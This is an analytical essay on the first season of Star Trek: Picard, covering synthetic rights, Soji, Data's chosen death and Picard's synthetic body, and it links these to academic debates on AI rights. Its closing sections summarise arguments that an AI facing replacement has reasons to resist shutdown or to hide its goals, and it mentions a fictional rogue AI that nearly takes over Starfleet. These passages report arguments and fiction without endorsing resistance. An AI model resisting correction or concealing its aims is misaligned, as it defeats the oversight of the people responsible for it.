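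Picard's argument is about what fear does to people. When Rios asks in the eighth episode whether the Romulans might be right, Picard concedes that they may be right about what happened 200,000 years ago, but says that the future is still open and that fear is "the great destroyer." In the finale he calls fear "an incompetent teacher." The history of the Zhat Vash supports this view. The danger they feared was real, but because of their fear they misunderstood it, and they killed synths for centuries without learning that the destroyers had to be called.

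Soji's refusal disproves Narek's fatalism, but another synth could still choose to summon the superbeings. Picard's appeal to her also relied less on trust than his speech suggests, because he made it after three of his friends had tried and failed to blow up the beacon.

Den of Geek gave the finale four stars out of five but called Soji "a blank slate for others to influence", which is a serious flaw in a story about her right to decide. The review also found it disturbing that Soong can switch Sutra off, since he presumably has the same power over every synth in the colony. Baker-Whitelaw adds that the other synths take no part in the debate and accept whatever Soji does. The show would have given much better evidence that synths are not all alike if they had argued among themselves, with some opposing Sutra from the start.

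### The threat that remains

The alliance still exists when the season ends. Sci-Fi Bulletin, which enjoyed the season overall, complained that the beings "just fold back and go home" when the portal closes, and GamesRadar+ thought the finale tied everything up in "an implausibly neat bow." TV Tropes notes that nothing prevents the alliance from investigating the call, and that nobody learns what the creature was or whether Picard could have reasoned with it. The synths of Coppelius still know how to build a beacon, and Oh is free to continue her work elsewhere, although Starfleet now knows what she did.

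Some viewers thought the creature resembled Control, a rogue AI that nearly takes over Starfleet in *Star Trek: Discovery*, a series set more than a century earlier. In January 2020, before the season had explained the Admonition, Ryan Britt's *Is the Zhat Vash in Star Trek* suggested that the Zhat Vash might fear Control, and pointed out that Control had access to time travel. The tentacles in the finale look a lot like a machine that Control sends back from the future. The official *Recap* mentions the likeness but says the alliance is probably much too old to be Control. Time travel could explain the difference in dates, but no scene in the season connects the two. Explaining the tentacles to Paste, Goldsman said it was hard not to think of Cthulhu, H. P. Lovecraft's tentacled monster, when imagining something huge that lurks behind the walls of the world.

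## How does the season argue that synthetic beings have rights?

*Picard*'s writers argue for synthetic rights through Soji's life rather than a court case. Two earlier *Star Trek* episodes had used legal cases. Data won the right to refuse dismantling in "The Measure of a Man", and in a 2001 episode of *Star Trek: Voyager* a holographic doctor won control of a novel he had written. The classicist Amy Norgard (2024), in *Artificial Life, Divinity, and Mythology in Star Trek*, points out that neither judge was prepared to call the winner a person.

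### Soji finds out what she is

Unlike Data, who always knew he was an android, Soji thinks she is a human scientist who had an ordinary childhood. On the captured Borg ship, she helps people who have escaped the Collective remember who they were before it absorbed them. Her own past turns out to be false. In the sixth episode, she scans her belongings, including her childhood photographs, and finds that they are all 37 months old.

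Narek then guides her through a recurring dream. She walks towards her father's workshop and sees herself as an unfinished doll on a table among orchids. When Narek tells her she is not real and locks her in to die, she tears her way out through the floor.

Narek is right that Soji's childhood never happened, but he could not have spent weeks deceiving her unless there was somebody to deceive. In an essay for the health-humanities site Synapsis, Rebecca Rosen (2021) notes that the doll's eyes are open and focused, while those of B-4, the dismantled android in the first episode, stare at nothing. She argues that a being who can witness and assess its own creation must be a person. Her argument is convincing for Soji because viewers share her dream and see how much it frightens her. It is weak as a general test, since a computer could describe how engineers built it without experiencing anything.

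Riker and Troi's family don't test Soji. She arrives on Nepenthe unable to trust anyone because Narek's kindness was a trick. When Picard answers her suspicion with sarcasm, Troi tells him off. Riker and Troi's daughter, Kestra, asks Soji blunt questions and tells her about Data. Soji tastes a garden tomato and says that real food is better. Troi, whose son died because he couldn't get a synthetic part, tells her that real isn't always better.

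### Data's daughter

Fractal neuronic cloning, the technique used to create Soji, is based on the idea that each of Data's artificial neurons carries the pattern of his whole mind, so a scientist could rebuild his mind from a single neuron. Soji eats, sleeps and bleeds, whereas Data had white skin and yellow eyes and never needed to sleep.

The bigger difference between Soji and Data is her feelings. In the older series, people could doubt that there was any feeling behind Data's behaviour. Norgard recalls a girlfriend who left Data because he was only imitating love. Nobody watching Soji in the locked room would think she is imitating fear. This makes her more sympathetic than Data, but Maddox's old complaint that people took Data's side because of how he looked also applies more strongly to her.

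Nussbaum doubts that Soji has inherited anything from Data. She describes Soji as "a generic human", without Data's curiosity or the strangeness of Lal, his first daughter. Soji tilts her head on Nepenthe, but little else on screen contradicts this. Nussbaum also finds it creepy that Maddox grew children from Data's remains, and complains that nobody in the story says so. Data offered to help with Maddox's research after the hearing, but that hardly amounts to agreeing to become a father after his death.

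Rosen's main criticism is that Picard wants to save Soji because she is Data's child, and that the season presents synthetic life as valuable because it lets a father live on. There is a lot to support this. The advanced synths on Coppelius all come from Data, and Picard protects them, while hardly anyone mourns the A500s, the labourers on Mars who had no such father. The best reply is that people often come to care about a group through one member they love, and the group's rights need not rest on the reason they started caring. By the finale Picard is asking Soji to make her own choice, not to live up to Data. Still, this reply would be stronger if he had ever stood up for a synth with no connection to his friend.

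### Data's last request and Picard's new body

Picard dies soon after the standoff at Coppelius. Jurati and Altan Soong transfer his mind into a golem, an artificial body Soong had been preparing for himself. Before Picard wakes in it, he meets Data in a simulation of Picard's house in France. Data's reconstructed mind has survived there, with his memories up to shortly before his death. Picard finally tells Data that he loves him.

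Data asks Picard to switch him off. "I want to live, however briefly, knowing that my life is finite", he says, and explains that peace, love and friendship are precious because they cannot last. Picard does as he asks, and inside the simulation Data grows old for the first time and crumbles to dust.

The wish has a precedent in a 1992 story, in which Data learned that he would one day die and told a friend that he found the news comforting. Picard's response is also a strong statement about rights, because he lets Data decide his own fate even though it means losing him again.

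Data's reason for dying is more open to question. A review of the finale on the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, written in lockdown in spring 2020, objects to the moral weight the season gives to a good death. Newspapers at the time were praising 90-year-olds who gave up their ventilators to younger patients. The reviewer asks why it is so good to die, and who benefits from the death of the old. The review also notes that the series exempts its own hero, because it could not continue without him. In the season's defence, Data makes this choice for himself, and nobody tells other synths to follow him. But no character argues for a long life, and the golem is also designed to have a limited lifespan. Soong assures Picard that he will have about as many years as he would have had without his brain disease.

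The writers saw the golem, Picard's new synthetic body, as the point of the whole season. In interviews collected by TrekCore, Chabon said they had planned Picard's death and return from early on and had discussed perhaps 25 ways of ending the story. They decided that if Picard was going to insist on the synths' right to exist, he had to prove it with his life. Goldsman told Paste that the new body was a test of the audience's empathy, because viewers would have to consider whether they felt differently about Picard now that he was synthetic. In an interview that Norgard quotes, Chabon says that a Picard who is an android "has to be Picard still."

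Picard has rights before his transfer into the golem, and the transfer changes only what his body is made of. Nobody thinks he loses his rights, so rights cannot depend on a body's material. This argument is a good answer to anyone who objects to synths because of what they are made of. It is less persuasive to someone who doubts that synths have minds, because Picard's mind began as a human one. Such a person might also say that Picard is dead and that the golem holds a copy that behaves like him.

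The writers also made Goldsman's test easy to pass. The golem looks exactly like the old Picard, including his wrinkles, and has no special powers. According to Norgard, later seasons barely mention the golem, so viewers can pass the test by forgetting that Picard's body is synthetic.

When Picard wakes, he asks, "Am I real?" Soji answers, "Of course you are." Her answer is the opposite of what Narek told her, and it may be the season's simplest statement of its view.

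Season three, released in 2023, reversed Data's death by bringing him back as a composite of his earlier selves, with emotions. Chabon was no longer running the series by then, and Data's return makes his farewell much less final than the first season's writers intended.

### Creators who fear their children

Norgard's reading helps explain the season's focus on mortality. Homer calls the Greek gods "deathless and ageless", and this separates them from humans more than their power does. The androids and computers of *Star Trek* have similar advantages, and according to the Admonition, organic beings turn on synths because of them. Norgard argues that the finale narrows the gap from both sides, as Data accepts death and Picard gains a few years of artificial life.

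Norgard compares the wider conflict with the *Theogony*, Hesiod's poem about the origins of the gods. Ouranos hates his children and traps them inside their mother, until his son Kronos castrates and overthrows him. Kronos swallows his own children for fear that one will replace him, but his son Zeus still does. Zeus then swallows the goddess Metis while she is pregnant. Fear passes from one generation to the next, as it does among the Zhat Vash and in the message that Sutra hears. Norgard thinks Picard shows how trust can break the cycle.

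The comparison with Kronos and Zeus fits the makers well, but the synths less so. Kronos and Zeus take their fathers' thrones, while the synths of Coppelius live quietly in hiding and show no wish to rule anyone until the fleet approaches. If long life is what turns humans against synths, making synths mortal removes the difference without teaching anyone to live with it, and does nothing for a synth who wants to live for a thousand years.

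### Do synths have to seem human?

The Los Angeles Review of Books blog objects that the season gives rights only to beings who match an ideal of the healthy human body. Soji passes for human, and Picard's synthetic body copies his original one exactly. The former Borg, by contrast, have mottled skin and visible implants, live in grey, dark spaces, and try to get rid of the machinery. The reviewer adds that the Borg are supposed to be horrifying because they change people without consent, yet nobody asked Picard whether he wanted a synthetic body.

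Making the heroine look human helps the argument because it removes every visible reason to treat her differently, so anyone who still wants her dead must object to her origin. The season also treats the former Borg with more sympathy than the objection suggests, and one of them, Seven of Nine, joins Picard's crew at the end. But viewers cannot learn from Soji's story what they would owe to a mind in an unfamiliar body. The only synthetic beings in the season who look nothing like humans are the ones coming through the portal. Rosen thinks Soji turns against them partly because she sees nothing of herself in them, though their intent to kill everyone would be reason enough.

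The technology ethicist Damien Patrick Williams makes a similar complaint on his blog, A Future Worth Thinking About. He enjoyed most of the season, but he thinks *Star Trek* accepts machine minds most readily when they try to be like humans. The Doctor from *Voyager* wanted to be more himself, and Williams wishes the writers had explored that, but they hardly consider holograms. He fears that the ending leaves viewers thinking of the Coppelius synths as "Some Of The Good Ones" while remaining suspicious of machines in general.

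Baker-Whitelaw says that most of those synths have no personalities or meaningful dialogue, and that this undercuts the claim that they are just as human as everyone else. A being doesn't need to be interesting to have rights, and Picard says the synths are like children, which might explain their silence. But viewers can judge a fictional mind only by what it says and does, and they see the colony for just two episodes, whereas they had known Data for more than a season before his hearing.

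Nussbaum goes further and thinks that agreeing to wipe out organic life puts Soji and the others beyond "any reasonable pity" and seems to confirm the bigots' view that they do not deserve to live. Her lack of pity is understandable, but her second conclusion doesn't follow, because people who plan an atrocity are still people. Others may stop them by force and put them on trial, but the plan does not make them property or justify killing synths who had no part in it.

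### The full rights dilemma

The season mostly avoids a problem faced by philosophers who write about artificial minds. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) considers machines that might be persons or might fall far short of it, when reasonable people couldn't rule out either on the evidence. If we refuse these machines full rights, we may be doing terrible wrongs to real persons, but if we grant them, we may sacrifice human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice.

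Suppose Rios's ship is failing and has only enough power to save either a wounded passenger or all five of his holograms. If the holograms are persons, saving the passenger means letting five people die, but if they aren't, saving them means letting a human die for the sake of software.

Schwitzgebel thinks an artificial person is possible. He argues that if two beings deserve different moral treatment, some relevant difference must explain it, and that there could be an AI with no such difference from a human. He answers several objections, two of which apply to Soji. The first is that an AI can be duplicated. Soji has a twin, and older synths share her face, but Schwitzgebel replies that an AI need not be easy to copy and that being unique matters less than people suppose. The second is that an AI owes its existence to its makers. He thinks its makers would therefore owe it more than they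 owe a stranger, as parents owe more to their children.

He also assumes that consciousness is crucial, so that an AI with the full human range of experience is a person and one with no experience is far from being one. The season puts Soji in the first group. Viewers see her dreams and know that her terror is real, and even her enemies act as though she has a mind, since they fear what she will decide to do. This makes it easy to say that killing her is wrong. It also removes the uncertainty that creates the dilemma, which a real government would still face because it could not see an AI's dreams from the inside. The season gives the doubtful cases, the A500s and the holograms, only minor parts in the story.

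The hearing over Data dealt more directly with the problem. *Should Robots Have Rights?* (Blog of the APA, 2022), by a teacher of computer ethics, takes Picard and the judge to mean that evidence may never settle who is sentient. The teacher suggests that whether a being meets the criteria may not matter, since a mistake could do so much harm. That was good advice about Data, because respecting his refusal meant giving up only one research project. Schwitzgebel argues that wrongly granting rights to a being that isn't sentient can also do harm.

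### Could rights make humans safer?

Some writers defend AI rights without first deciding whether any AI is conscious. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the fact that the law treats an AI as its owner's property. If an AI's goals match its owner's by only 40 per cent, the owner will want to replace it with one that matches by 80 per cent. A capable AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, which gives humans a stronger reason to shut it down. Each side does best by striking first, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off.

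The standoff at Coppelius has the same structure, and Riker's offer of protection ends it. Salib and Goldstein, however, doubt that a right not to be harmed would keep the peace for long on its own, because humans cannot credibly promise to respect it as AI grows more powerful, and because humans lose about as much from it as the AI gains. Soji raises the problem of credibility when she reminds Picard how the Federation has treated synths before.

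Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Trade benefits both sides and can continue indefinitely, so a side that attacked would lose the gains from future deals. The synths of Coppelius have plenty to trade. Their makers understand the positronic technology that could have cured Riker and Troi's son, and the Federation could offer materials and safe passage in return, but nobody in the season suggests this. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would not solve everything. It would also give no protection against a power like the synthetic alliance, which appears to need nothing from organic life.

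In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) similarly argues that threatening to destroy an intelligent machine unless it shares your values teaches it to hide what it wants, and proposes a social contract instead of threats. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) also suggests that a stable legal status could give advanced AI a reason to cooperate.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that humans could still switch off a dangerous AI that had rights, provided fair procedures governed the off-switch, because the law already balances one person's rights against another's. The season shows why those procedures matter when Soong switches off Sutra. His action is easy to defend in an emergency, but a person with rights would then get a hearing. Sutra gets none, and the season ends without anyone asking what should happen to her.

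### The season in debates about real AI

Williams is one of the few writers on AI ethics who discuss this season by name. AI safety researchers seem to have paid it little or no attention, and there is no sign that it has influenced their work or any law.

In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) searched 270 publications on the moral standing of artificial beings and found *Star Trek* mentioned in 23 of them, or 8.5 per cent. Isaac Asimov, known for his robot stories, appeared in 71. The *Star Trek* count covers the whole franchise, and Harris says that such works usually serve only as a familiar reference point.

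Philosophers who take an example from *Star Trek* tend to choose the 1989 hearing about Data. The teacher on the Blog of the APA shows a clip of it in class, and The Conversation's *If a robot is conscious, is it OK to turn it off?* uses it to ask what gives any being moral standing. The hearing suits that question better than Soji's story because the judge has to rule even though nobody in the courtroom can prove that Data is conscious.
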